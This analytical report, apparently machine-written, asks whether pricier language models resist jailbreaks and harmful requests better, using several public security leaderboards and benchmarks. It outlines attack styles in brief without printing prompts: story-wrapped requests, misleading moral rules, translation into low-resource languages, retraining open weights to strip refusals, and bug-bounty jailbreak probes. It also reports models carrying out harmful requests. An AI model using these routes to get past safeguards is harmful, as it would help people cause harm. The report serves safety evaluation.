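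Timm and colleagues also tested three older flagships. They found universal jailbreaks for the cheapest, Grok 4.3, but none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 cost $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output in June, according to LLM Suite. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, and *Public LLM API Prices* lists GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Of the seven models tested, the three that broke were the three cheapest. If price were unrelated to which models broke, this would happen one time in 35.

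That figure overstates the evidence because the seven models come from only four companies, so they are not independent of each other, and the same is true of the models in Lumen-bench. Counting by developer still gives two weak and two strong, and the odds are still one in six.

The older models are more useful for comparisons within a company. Grok 4.5 has more than twice the blended price of Grok 4.3 ($5.00 against $2.19), but random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, and FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for either. That result gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to break each model, so the two could still differ. Neither company's more expensive model was measurably harder to jailbreak overall.

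Prices have also changed since the test. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the model's price to $4 and $20 on August 21, as a promotion. Its blended price fell by about a third, to $16, although the model itself stayed the same. The cut doesn't change the order of the four, but it shows how quickly a company can change a price for commercial reasons.

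By December 2026, Google was offering Gemini 4, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a successor to Fable 5 at $8 and $40. Both are included in a newer tracker from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that says it pays for its public tests itself. The tracker limits effort by fixing the number of attempts. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Argon had the best result of any model, although Google's earlier flagship had yielded 249 universal jailbreaks. Prompt injection is a different problem, however, so this does not show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.

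### Why capability matters for price

More capable models usually cost more. If capability also made models harder to jailbreak, expensive models would tend to be more robust even if their developers spent nothing extra on safeguards. Davies says people once expected that a clever enough model would understand what an attacker was doing and refuse.

His evidence against it comes from a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models in various situations. He plotted each model's robustness in the competition against its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The plot did not include the hours in the table above. More capable models tended to be more robust, but only slightly. FAR.AI's summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, meaning a straight line based on GPQA scores accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness.

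The correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.31, the square root of 0.097. If the correlation between price and capability were as high as 0.8, and price were linked to robustness only through capability, the correlation between price and robustness would be about 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25. Price would then account for about 6% of the variation in robustness. Capability alone could therefore give price only a weak link to robustness, though the link could be stronger for another reason, such as richer developers spending more on safeguards.

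The 0.097 figure needs some caution because Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The summary also gives no margin of error. Davies contrasts the shallow slope with the roughly fortyfold rise from ten minutes to seven hours, but the slope is based on a competition score across many models, while the rise is in working time on two.

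### Does investment explain the differences?

Davies and FAR.AI both think robustness comes mainly from deliberate engineering. Davies points to separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations and to extra training against attacks. Timm and colleagues think the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences. They trace Anthropic's defences to classifiers it deployed in May 2025, and OpenAI's to safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT Agent that July.

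This explanation is plausible, but neither body measured investment or gave budgets, staff numbers or hours of work for any developer. Comparing the four flagships FAR.AI tested also can't separate the effect of investment from that of price, because the two models with a long record of layered defences are also the two expensive ones. And if the only evidence that a company invested too little is that its model broke, no result could count against the theory.

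Comparisons within a single model come closer to a test, since the developer, price and general capability stay the same. The institute's gap between ten minutes and five hours is one example, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is another. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before they reached the model, but almost none of those in the other four fields. Biology was also the only field in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Gemini. SpaceXAI seems to have similarly strengthened its biology safeguards, since the expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while results in the other fields did not improve.

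Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the judge missed the most successes in biology, which would make any model look stronger there. Blocking requests before they reach the model doesn't fully explain the results either. OpenAI's service let through nearly all the plain chemical requests, yet no attack in that field became a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its protection must have come from another layer, such as refusal training or checks on the output.

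The within-model evidence supports the claim that targeted safeguards work, but not the broader claim that robustness takes a lot of money. FAR.AI intends its recommendations to help developers reach its minimum standard "at low cost", and its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls the weaknesses "preventable with engineering that exists today". If so, a developer could protect a cheap model too. Google could surely have afforded more protection for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the model's 249 jailbreaks.

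A better test would include a cheap model from a company with a robust flagship. OpenAI was selling one that same week, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 for input and $6 for output, slightly less than Grok 4.5, but FAR.AI tested only flagships. If Luna resisted the 1,500 attacks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the developer's safeguards would explain the leaderboard better than price does. If it broke as often as Grok 4.5, there would be much stronger evidence that price matters than the results from four flagships provide.

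## Whether the link survives access, model age and developer

Nobody has yet run FAR.AI's attacks on both a robust flagship model and a cheap model from the same developer, so the link with price has to be tested on existing data. Lumen-bench, with 30 priced models, is the only data set large enough to divide into groups. Its correlation of −0.378 between price and harmful actions could be due to price itself or to access, model age or developer, which are all correlated with price.

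### Splitting Lumen-bench by access

Open and closed models sit at opposite ends of the price range:

| Price tier | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 9 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 1 |
| Mid | 5 | 3 |
| Premium | 1 | 5 |

The median open-weight model costs $0.39 per million tokens and the median closed model costs $3.25, so comparing the budget tier with the premium tier mostly means comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

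Ranking the two groups separately removes this problem. Bonás and colleagues report a correlation only for the whole panel, so the figures below for each group are new calculations from the prices and results they published.

The 110 paired trials of harmful requests make a convenient start because the numbers are small. These are the nine closed models, with rank 1 for the lowest price and the fewest harmful actions:

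| Model | Blended price | Harmful actions, of 110 | Price rank | Harm rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiazinho-4 | $0.65 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | $1.19 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $1.30 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | $1.56 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Sabiá-4 | $3.25 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | $4.00 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 12.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | $6.50 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
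| Gemini-3.1-Pro | $9.50 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 | 30.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | $11.88 | 0 | 9 | 2.5 | 42.25 |

Four models took no harmful action, so they share the average of ranks 1 to 4. The short formula for ρ assumes that there are no ties. A longer one allows for them:

ρ = (*A* + *B* − *D*) ÷ (2√(*A* × *B*))

Here *D* is the sum of the squared differences, 202. *A* and *B* measure the spread of each set of ranks by adding up the squared distances from the average rank. *A* is 60 for the prices, and *B* is 55 for the harmful actions because ties reduce the spread. So ρ = (60 + 55 − 202) ÷ (2√3,300) = −0.76.

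The same calculation for the other groups, repeated with each model's rate over the full benchmark of 6,480 trials, gives:

| Models | ρ from the 110 paired trials | ρ from the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| 21 open-weight | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| 9 closed | −0.76 | −0.80 |

Price was almost unrelated to how often open-weight models did harm, but among closed models, the more expensive ones did harm clearly less often. Both results are imprecise. With the method used earlier for the whole panel, the 95% interval for the full benchmark runs from −0.50 to +0.36 for open-weight models and from −0.96 to −0.28 for closed ones. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the groups may be smaller than it looks.

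A partial correlation puts the split into one number. It asks how strongly two things go together once a third is held fixed. Across the 30 models, being closed has a correlation of 0.63 with price rank and −0.34 with harm rank. Then:

partial ρ = (−0.378 − 0.63 × −0.34) ÷ √((1 − 0.63²) × (1 − 0.34²)) = −0.22

Access thus accounts for a good part of the original link. The remaining link has an interval from about −0.55 to +0.16, so it could be zero.

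Access by itself is a poor predictor of harm, though. Ten of the 21 open-weight models carried out fewer than 1% of the requests, as did four of the nine closed models, a similar share. The groups differ at the high end, where nine open-weight models had rates above the 6.36% of GPT-4.1-mini, the worst closed model. Bonás and colleagues similarly say that access is associated with the extremes of the ranking but not with its middle.

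### What the closed result rests on

The correlation between price and harm among the nine closed models (ρ = −0.80) seems like good evidence that price matters. If price had no bearing on harm and the models were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, only 1–2% of the time. The correlation also doesn't depend on any one developer, since ρ stays between −0.68 and −0.97 when each of the four is left out in turn.

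But the nine models are not independent, and they are not nine separate decisions about how much to spend on safety. OpenAI made four of them, Google two, Maritaca AI two and Anthropic one. The four cheapest are all the small versions of something larger:

| Smaller model | Harmful-action rate | Larger model | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.36% | GPT-4.1 | 1.50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% | GPT-5.4 | 0.00% |
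| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 2.31% | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.00% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 6.03% | Sabiá-4 | 1.22% |

The larger model did better in every pair, although the OpenAI pair in the second row differs by only three harmful actions in 6,480 trials. The apparent effect of price may be an effect of size, since a larger model may be better at recognising that a request to "configure a filter" is a request to discriminate. Within the four small models ρ is −0.40, and within the five others it is −0.45, but both values are almost meaningless with so few models. Most of the −0.80 comes from the difference between the small models and the others.

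Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful action despite being its developer's small model, which suggests that size doesn't explain everything. But it costs $4.00, more than twice as much as any of the other four small models. Its result is therefore consistent with a link between price and safety as well as with an effect of Anthropic's training, and nine models are too few to separate the two explanations.

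The closed models also differed little, ranging from 0% to 6.36%, whereas the open-weight ones ranged from 0.08% to 45.99%. A buyer who has already decided on a closed model could gain at most about six percentage points by paying more, and GPT-5-mini offers nearly all of that gain at $1.56.

### What open access changes

There are good reasons to expect open-weight models to be easier to misuse. A company that runs its own closed model can add classifiers and watch for a user who keeps rewording the same forbidden question. It can also close the user's account, as OpenAI did with the China Media Project's. An attacker who has downloaded a model has no account to lose and can make unlimited attempts.

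The downloader can also undo the model's refusal training by retraining it on examples of compliance. Some developers publish a filter to go with their open models. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, notes in its study of open models that using Microsoft's content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, is optional.

According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk by Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. At that ratio, if a closed model took the UK AI Security Institute five hours to break, a comparable open-weight one would take 20 minutes. The figure is rough, since the summary doesn't specify which models it covers or how the institute arrived at it. In the talk, Davies said only that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can directly manipulate the weights. That wording suggests that the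 figure includes attacks that alter the model. None of the benchmarks in the earlier sections included such attacks, so the figure can't be compared with their attack success rates.

The risk also depends on who the attacker is. The small firm's customers can't retrain DeepSeek-V4-Flash through a chat window, whoever runs it. They can only send messages, as the simulated users in Lumen-bench did. The firm's risk therefore depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse and on the filters used with it, including any the firm adds. A government worried about terrorists has far more reason than a company with a chatbot to care whether people can remove a model's safeguards.

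Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 open models on ten prompts, ten times each, for 1,700 responses. One prompt was a request for the addresses of the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, and 44% of the responses to it were harmful, though the addresses were often wrong. ADL's guardrail score combined how often a model refused, how often it produced harmful content, and how often it used an evasion such as "for educational purposes only" before answering.

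The scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, but it refused almost everything, so ADL excluded it from most results as an outlier. ADL also tested two closed models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94, higher than Phi-4, while the newer GPT-5 scored 75, lower than both.

GPT-5's low score may be due as much to the scoring method as to the model. OpenAI trained it to give partial or general answers to borderline questions that GPT-4o would have refused, and refusals raise the score. Software searched the responses for phrases and keywords, so a careful answer that mentioned a weapon could count as harmful, although people reviewed some of the results. ADL calls the study exploratory and its sample unrepresentative. Still, the open models' scores spanned 27 points, and a closed model scored within that range.

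A larger comparison shows a gap in the same direction. In aiXamine's extended results, excluding derivatives that other groups made by retraining, the median jailbreak score is 70.4 for the ten closed models and 58.3 for the 25 open-weight ones. (Both medians were calculated for this report.) However, scores in both groups range from the mid-40s to about 99, and part of the gap may come from the closed models' filters rather than from training.

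### Newer models and falling prices

Alibaba's models show how much compliance with harmful requests can change from one generation to the next. Qwen3-14B, which costs $1.14, carried out 57 of the 110 harmful requests in the paired trials. Qwen3.5-9B, from the next generation, carried out 6 and costs $0.125, about a ninth as much. Inability doesn't explain the difference, since the newer model completed 99 of the 110 legitimate tasks, against 106 for the older one.

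The pattern holds beyond this pair. Over the full benchmark, the four Qwen3 models had rates from 15.34% to 45.99%, and the four Qwen3.5 models had rates from 0.25% to 2.53%. The highest Qwen3.5 rate was about a sixth of the lowest Qwen3 rate. If generation made no difference, all four newer models would have lower rates than all four older ones one time in 70.

Other developers' models also improved, at nearly constant prices. GPT-4.1-mini costs $1.30 and took about 412 harmful actions, while GPT-5-mini costs $1.56 and took three. GPT-5-mini also did better than the full GPT-4.1, which costs four times as much. Meta's rate fell from 27.55% with Llama-3.3-70B, at $0.27, to 3.56% with the newer Llama-4-Scout, at $0.24. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Scout completed only 50 of the legitimate tasks, while Llama-3.3 completed 97. Counting only the pairs in which each model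 completed the legitimate task, Scout still did better, taking harmful actions in 10% of its pairs compared with 37% for Llama-3.3.

These are openly harmful requests without jailbreaks. Deniz and colleagues tested old and new models with jailbreaks, and most of their comparisons show progress too:

| Developer and access | Jailbreak score, oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, closed | GPT-4o: 51.4; GPT-5 mini: 90.2 |
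| Anthropic, closed | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 70.5; Claude Haiku 4.5: 98.5 |
| xAI, closed | Grok 3 mini: 47.4; Grok 4 Fast: 73.2; Grok 4.1 Fast: 78.1 |
| Google, closed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 50.3; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 49.7; Gemini 3 Flash: 70.3 |
| Google, open-weight | Gemma 2 27B: 67.0; Gemma 3 27B: 48.0; Gemma 4 31B: 73.6 |
| Meta, open-weight | Llama 3.3 70B: 47.8; Llama 4 Scout: 56.4 |

Scores rose in seven of the nine steps from one model to the next. The Anthropic comparison is the cleanest because each model is the small one of its generation. OpenAI's robustness score rose 39 points even though the comparison is between a full-size model and a newer small one. The largest gains, between 20 and 39 points, are well above the 12-point gap between closed and open-weight models.

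Newer models don't always score better, however. Gemma 3 scored 19 points below Gemma 2, and GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o in ADL's test. Some of the improvement in the table may also be specific to aiXamine's attacks, which developers had more time to train newer models against.

Prices keep changing, and when old and new models cost different amounts, age can bias the price comparison in either direction. Suppose a developer has an old model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% and a new one with 20%. If the new model launches at $2 while the old one stays at its original $8, the more expensive model is easier to jailbreak, and a study that ignores age may miss a real benefit of higher prices. If instead the new model launches at $8 and the developer cuts the old one to $2, the cheaper model is easier to jailbreak, and the study will attribute the effect of age to price.

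In Lumen-bench, GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5-mini but costs four times as much. The two Llama 3 models are old and very cheap, and they often give harmful responses.

Removing a few older models shows how sensitive the open-weight result is:

| Open-weight models included | ρ between price and harm |
|---|---|
| All 21 | −0.09 |
| Without the two Llama 3 models | +0.01 |
| Without the four Qwen3 models | −0.48 |

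The Llama 3 models are cheap and did badly, so they make ρ negative. The Qwen3 models did just as badly at middling prices, and including them obscures a link that appears among the other 17. A stronger result is not in itself a reason to prefer the last row, because choosing which models to drop after seeing their rates can produce almost any answer. Those 17 models also still differ in age and developer. But the near-zero correlation among open-weight models is much weaker evidence against a link with price than it appears, because it depends on four models from one company.

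A fair test would compare models released within a few months of each other, using their prices on the day of the test. Lumen-bench covers releases from 2024 to 2026, and its 30 models are too few to divide by both access and release date.

### How much depends on the developer

A model's developer predicts its harmful-action rate in Lumen-bench better than its price does. One way to measure this is to rank the 30 models by that rate and calculate how much of the spread in ranks lies between groups rather than within them. Even random groups would appear to explain some of the spread, and more groups would appear to explain more, because a group with only one model has no spread within it. The last column corrects for this.

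| What one knows about the model | Share of the spread explained | Share expected by chance | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its price rank | 14% | 3% | 11% |
| Its developer (9 groups) | 54% | 28% | 36% |
| Its product line (13 groups) | 88% | 41% | 79% |

A product line here means one developer's related models, such as GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, Gemma, Qwen3 or Qwen3.5. Llama and Mistral each count as one line, although their models come from several releases. These shares are new calculations, and they can't be added together because they overlap.

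The jump from 36% to 79% shows that a company's name is too coarse a guide. Alibaba made the three worst models on the panel and two of the nine best. OpenAI's seven models had harmful-action rates from 0% to 6.36%. A buyer needs to know how a developer trained a particular line of models, and a model's generation often reveals more about that than its brand does.

Even so, the more expensive model usually did less harm when models came from the same developer and, mostly, the same generation. The 13 lines contain 26 pairs of models whose prices can be compared. The more expensive model had the lower harmful-action rate in 18 pairs and the higher rate in seven, with one tie. Many of the differences are tiny, and some pairs share models, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from 26 independent pairs. The result fits the first of the two expectations at the start, that more expensive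 models should do better even among comparable ones, but larger size would explain it equally well.

That pattern holds for undisguised requests to do something wrong. Jailbreak results within a developer's range of models were much more mixed, in both Cisco's test and aiXamine. A larger model may be better at recognizing that an undisguised request is wrong without being any harder to trick.

There is more direct evidence that training matters when size is fixed. Deniz and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of R1, a case of the distillation that Cisco suspected of weakening safeguards. The two models have the same architecture and the same number of parameters, so they should cost about the same to run. Yet the retrained version scored lower on all three of these measures:

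| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Safe handling of harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Correct answers when the wording is subtly altered | 56.9 | 2.6 |

The last measure uses ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, rather than harmful requests, so the collapse on it doesn't show that safeguards collapsed. The drop on jailbreaks was 11.5 points.

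Deniz and colleagues think the cause is a missing training step. In a full distillation, the small model first learns to copy the large model's answers. It then writes its own answers, and training moves them closer to what the large model would have written. DeepSeek's distilled models skipped the second step because the small and large models split text into different tokens, so their predictions can't be lined up. The small model therefore learned to reproduce the large one's exact words with great confidence, but wasn't trained to recover when a small change in the input made it go wrong.

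To check this, the researchers fed 50 altered prompts to the original and retrained models and compared their internal states. A similarity of 1 means the states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.09 for the version distilled from R1 and 0.83 for another company's distillation of the same Llama model, which kept a correction of that kind. This supports the explanation for altered wording. It is less clear that the same mechanism weakened resistance to jailbreaks, because the researchers did not examine jailbreaks this way.

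Cisco's suspicion about distillation has some support for small retrained models, but not for the full-size R1. The damage also came from a particular training choice, since the other company's version of the same model, which kept the correction, held up much better on the altered wording.

### The same weights at different prices

Comparing the same model at two prices holds access, age, developer and size constant. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 without retraining the model. If FAR.AI had repeated its 1,500 attacks right after the cut, there is no reason to think that more of them would have succeeded.

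A price change alone can still alter a correlation across models. Among the four flagships that FAR.AI tested, ρ between price and the number of universal jailbreaks was −0.95. If OpenAI had cut its price further, to just below Gemini 3.1 Pro's $9.50, ρ would have weakened to −0.63, even though every model would have been as easy to break as before.

Open-weight models provide such cases more often, because several hosts can sell the same parameters. In the archive of Bonás and colleagues, a million input tokens plus a million output tokens on GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.23. F5's leaderboard implies $0.75 for the same amount, more than three times as much. If the input and output rates both rose in that proportion, the model's blended price would go from $0.15 to about $0.50, which would move it out of Lumen-bench's budget tier without any change to its refusal training.

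The service around the model can differ, however. Imagine two hosts that sell the same open-weight model, which has an ASR of 60% when nothing else protects it. The first charges $0.20 and runs no filter. The second charges $0.40 and runs a filter that stops 80% of the harmful answers:

- First host: ASR of 60%
- Second host: 60% × (1 − 0.80) = 12%

The second host is both more expensive and more robust. Its filter provides the protection and may also explain the higher price. If the host cut its price to $0.15 but kept the filter, the ASR would stay at 12%. Switching the filter off would return the ASR to 60%, and customers couldn't tell from the price if it stayed the same. A real filter might protect less well than this, since a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter.

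Lumen-bench contains a real experiment of this kind, since every model ran under both the ethical and the neutral prompt with the same weights and at the same price per token. Bonás and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares each language model with itself, and found that the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by about 11.5, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 20.1. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) That figure covers 27 models, because the other three never took a harmful action under either prompt.

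Money could still affect robustness indirectly. A developer that expects to charge $10 per million tokens may hire more people to attack the model before release, then train the model on what they find. Later price cuts wouldn't undo that training. If price matters in this way, the relevant measure is the revenue the developer expected while training the model. A host's current prices are a poor guide to that revenue, and for an open-weight model they may be no guide at all.

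## How the choice of evaluator changes the ranking

Single-message attacks got past GPT-5.4 in 2.74% of Cisco's tests. In September 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* ranked the same model as the most vulnerable, with 492 successes in 1,385 attacks, or 36%. Attacks on the cheaper GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often in 0DIN's tests, at 17% and 14%. Both evaluators ran more than a thousand attacks on GPT-5.4, so chance can't explain the difference between their results for that model.

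### Where 0DIN's attacks come from

0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, pays outside researchers for new ways to break AI models. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak. According to *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025), 0DIN runs each submission on every model in the programme and pays if at least one model scores 70% or more. The validated attacks become probes, which software can repeat against any model.

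Every 0DIN probe has already worked on at least one model, so a model that researchers spend more time on will look weaker. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, but researchers spend twice as long on the first and find 200 attacks that work only on it, compared with 100 that work only on the second. When 0DIN runs all 300 attacks on both models, the first fails on 67% of them and the second on 33%.

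0DIN's list of eligible models has twelve entries for OpenAI and nine for Anthropic but names no Chinese developer, which suggests where testers focus. 0DIN also pays nothing for getting an Anthropic model to help with illicit drugs, but doesn't exclude this for OpenAI or Google models. Any drug-related probes are therefore more likely to come from work on other companies' models than on Anthropic's.

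0DIN calls its data live, but it reported the same 492 successful attacks out of 1,385 against GPT-5.4 in July and September. Between those months, the average attack success rate across all models fell from 18.0% to 7.2%, though some of that fall may reflect a change in which models 0DIN counted. Four of the five models ranked most vulnerable in July had left the top five by September. Meta's Llama 4 Scout ranked first in July, with a 62% attack success rate.

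Selection may not be the only explanation, because Cisco's own multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4. Cisco's test also ranks GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same order as 0DIN does, with Haiku the most robust.

### The same models under four evaluators

This table covers 19 models that at least two of four evaluators tested. Each evaluator's ranking includes only the models in the table that it tested. Rank 1 is the most robust, and the score follows each rank in brackets. Lower scores are better for Cisco and 0DIN, and higher scores are better for F5 and aiXamine.

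| Model | Cisco, multi-turn | F5, CASI | 0DIN | aiXamine, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 (13.5%) | 1 (98.3) | 1 (14%) | 3 (98.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 (13.0%) | 2 (98.2) | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 (13.4%) | 3 (97.0) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (16.2%) | 4 (95.9) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 (11.2%) | 5 (95.5) | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 (24.7%) | 6 (95.4) | 5 (36%) | – |
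| GPT-5.2 | 8 (23.5%) | 7 (92.6) | 4 (34%) | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 3 (12.6%) | 8 (91.5) | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 9 (91.0) | – | 2 (99.2) |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 10 (89.6) | 3 (34%) | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 11 (88.1) | – | 1 (99.5) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 (12.2%) | 12 (87.1) | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 13 (85.8) | 2 (17%) | 5 (90.2) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 14 (83.7) | – | 7 (70.5) |
| Grok 4 Fast | – | 15 (80.7) | – | 6 (73.2) |
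| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 16 (75.8) | – | 4 (91.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 17 (72.6) | – | 9 (51.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 (73.4%) | 18 (64.4) | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | – | 6 (62%) | 8 (56.4) |

F5 publishes new scores every month. The table uses those from May 2026 where possible and otherwise from between October 2025 and April 2026. The 0DIN figures for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Scout are from July. Grok 4.1 Fast is missing because Cisco scored its two modes separately.

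For each pair of evaluators, the next table gives the rank correlation between the two evaluators and between price and vulnerability, using only the models both tested. A negative price correlation means that more expensive models are harder to jailbreak. Prices are F5's cost figures, except for Gemini 3 Pro, where the table uses the price of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Evaluators | Shared models | Agreement (ρ) | Price and vulnerability under F5 | Price and vulnerability under the other evaluator |
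|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 and aiXamine | 8 | 0.74 | −0.83 | −0.48 |
| F5 and Cisco, multi-turn | 10 | 0.14 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| F5 and 0DIN | 5 | 0.00 | −0.40 | +0.90 |

The apparent effect of price depends on the evaluator, even when the models and prices stay the same. Across five models, 0DIN's results suggest that more expensive models are easier to jailbreak, while F5's suggest that they are harder to jailbreak. Across ten models, F5's results show a moderate link between price and resistance to jailbreaking, but that link is absent from Cisco's multi-turn attack results.

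None of these correlations is precise. For the ten models that F5 and Cisco share, the approximate 95% intervals run from −0.85 to +0.21 under F5 and from −0.63 to +0.63 under Cisco, so the true correlations could be identical. Adding or removing a single model can also change a correlation a lot. Adding Llama 4 Scout, which is very cheap and did worst, cuts 0DIN's correlation from +0.90 to +0.09. Removing DeepSeek-R1, for which F5's figures imply an oddly low price, weakens aiXamine's from −0.48 to −0.21.

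The evaluators' rankings agree most closely when the models' scores are far apart. The eight models that both F5 and aiXamine tested span nearly 48 points on aiXamine's scale. F5 and Cisco have ten models in common. Nine of these have F5 scores between 87 and 98, and F5 and Cisco rank those nine quite differently. Both rank the tenth, Gemini 3 Pro, last.

F5's own rankings also change considerably from month to month. Seven models appear in its top ten in both May and June 2026, and the correlation between the two months' rankings is only 0.54. All three Qwen3.5 models in the list fell by 10 to 18 points in June, and the largest had recovered by August. xAI's Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 in July to 70.28 in August. F5 adds new attacks over time, and hosted models can change too. Its archive also has identical CASI tables for February and April, so one of them is probably a copying error.

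### Different harms and different attacks

Evaluators test for different harms, and a developer may protect against only some of them. FAR.AI asks about weapons and cyberattacks, while Cisco's single-turn attacks succeed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. GPT-5.6 failed 36% of probes in 0DIN's July list, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. 0DIN does not specify which GPT-5.6 it tested, but both results could be right even for the same model. Safeguards built for the most serious requests would do little to lower the failure rate on a broader set of probes, and FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a field.

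The style of attack can reverse the ranking of developers. One method hides a harmful request in a short story and asks for a literary analysis. In a study of 26 models summarised in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), Anthropic's models resisted this method best. It worked 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% of the time on Qwen3 Max.

Another method supplies a misleading moral rule and asks the model to judge an action by it. F5 Labs (2026) gives these success rates from a study by Su, Zheng, Diao and Li:

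| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% |

The first five models are also in ascending order of price, so among them ρ is +1. Su and colleagues think larger models accept the rule more readily because they follow instructions better. The result is weak evidence about jailbreaks in the usual sense, because giving a wrong verdict about a story differs from helping with a crime.

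Attacks that adapt to a model's replies also produce a different ranking from fixed attacks, as Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn results showed. How an evaluator assembles fixed attacks may matter less. Timm and colleagues compared random and expert-built attacks on the two models they jailbroke, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in all five fields. Across the ten combinations of model and field, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert found more jailbreaks, but mostly in combinations where random search had already found some. Both methods, however, drew on the same 67 components, so this only shows agreement within one evaluator's collection.

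### Language, instructions and filters

Tests given only in English, such as aiXamine, may miss weaknesses that appear in other languages. Under the ethical system prompt in Lumen-bench, 14 of the 30 models did more harm in Hindi than in English, four did less and 12 did the same. Bilingual reviewers did not systematically check the machine translations, so poor wording may account for part of the difference. Bonás and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised GPT-4's jailbreak rate from under 1% to 79%.

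Evaluators also use different instructions and settings. Cisco tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, while aiXamine left the providers' filters on. In Lumen-bench, changing the system prompt alone changed the harmful-action rate almost fivefold. Lumen-bench also ran GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 with their provider's default settings for randomness and response length, but used fixed settings for the other 28 models.

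A hosted model can also change under the same name. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers demonstrated a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model for 18 days and returned it with a retrained classifier. F5's score of 98.01 is for this revised version, not the one available in early June. When Grok scored far higher than its predecessor, F5 could not tell whether xAI had changed the model's behaviour permanently or had just rewritten a system prompt. Results for downloaded weights are easier to repeat because the weights stay the same until someone alters them.

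### Judges and refusals

Two judges can rate the harm of the same responses differently. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected more than seven million responses from 21 open-weight models and had two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each label every response as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help.

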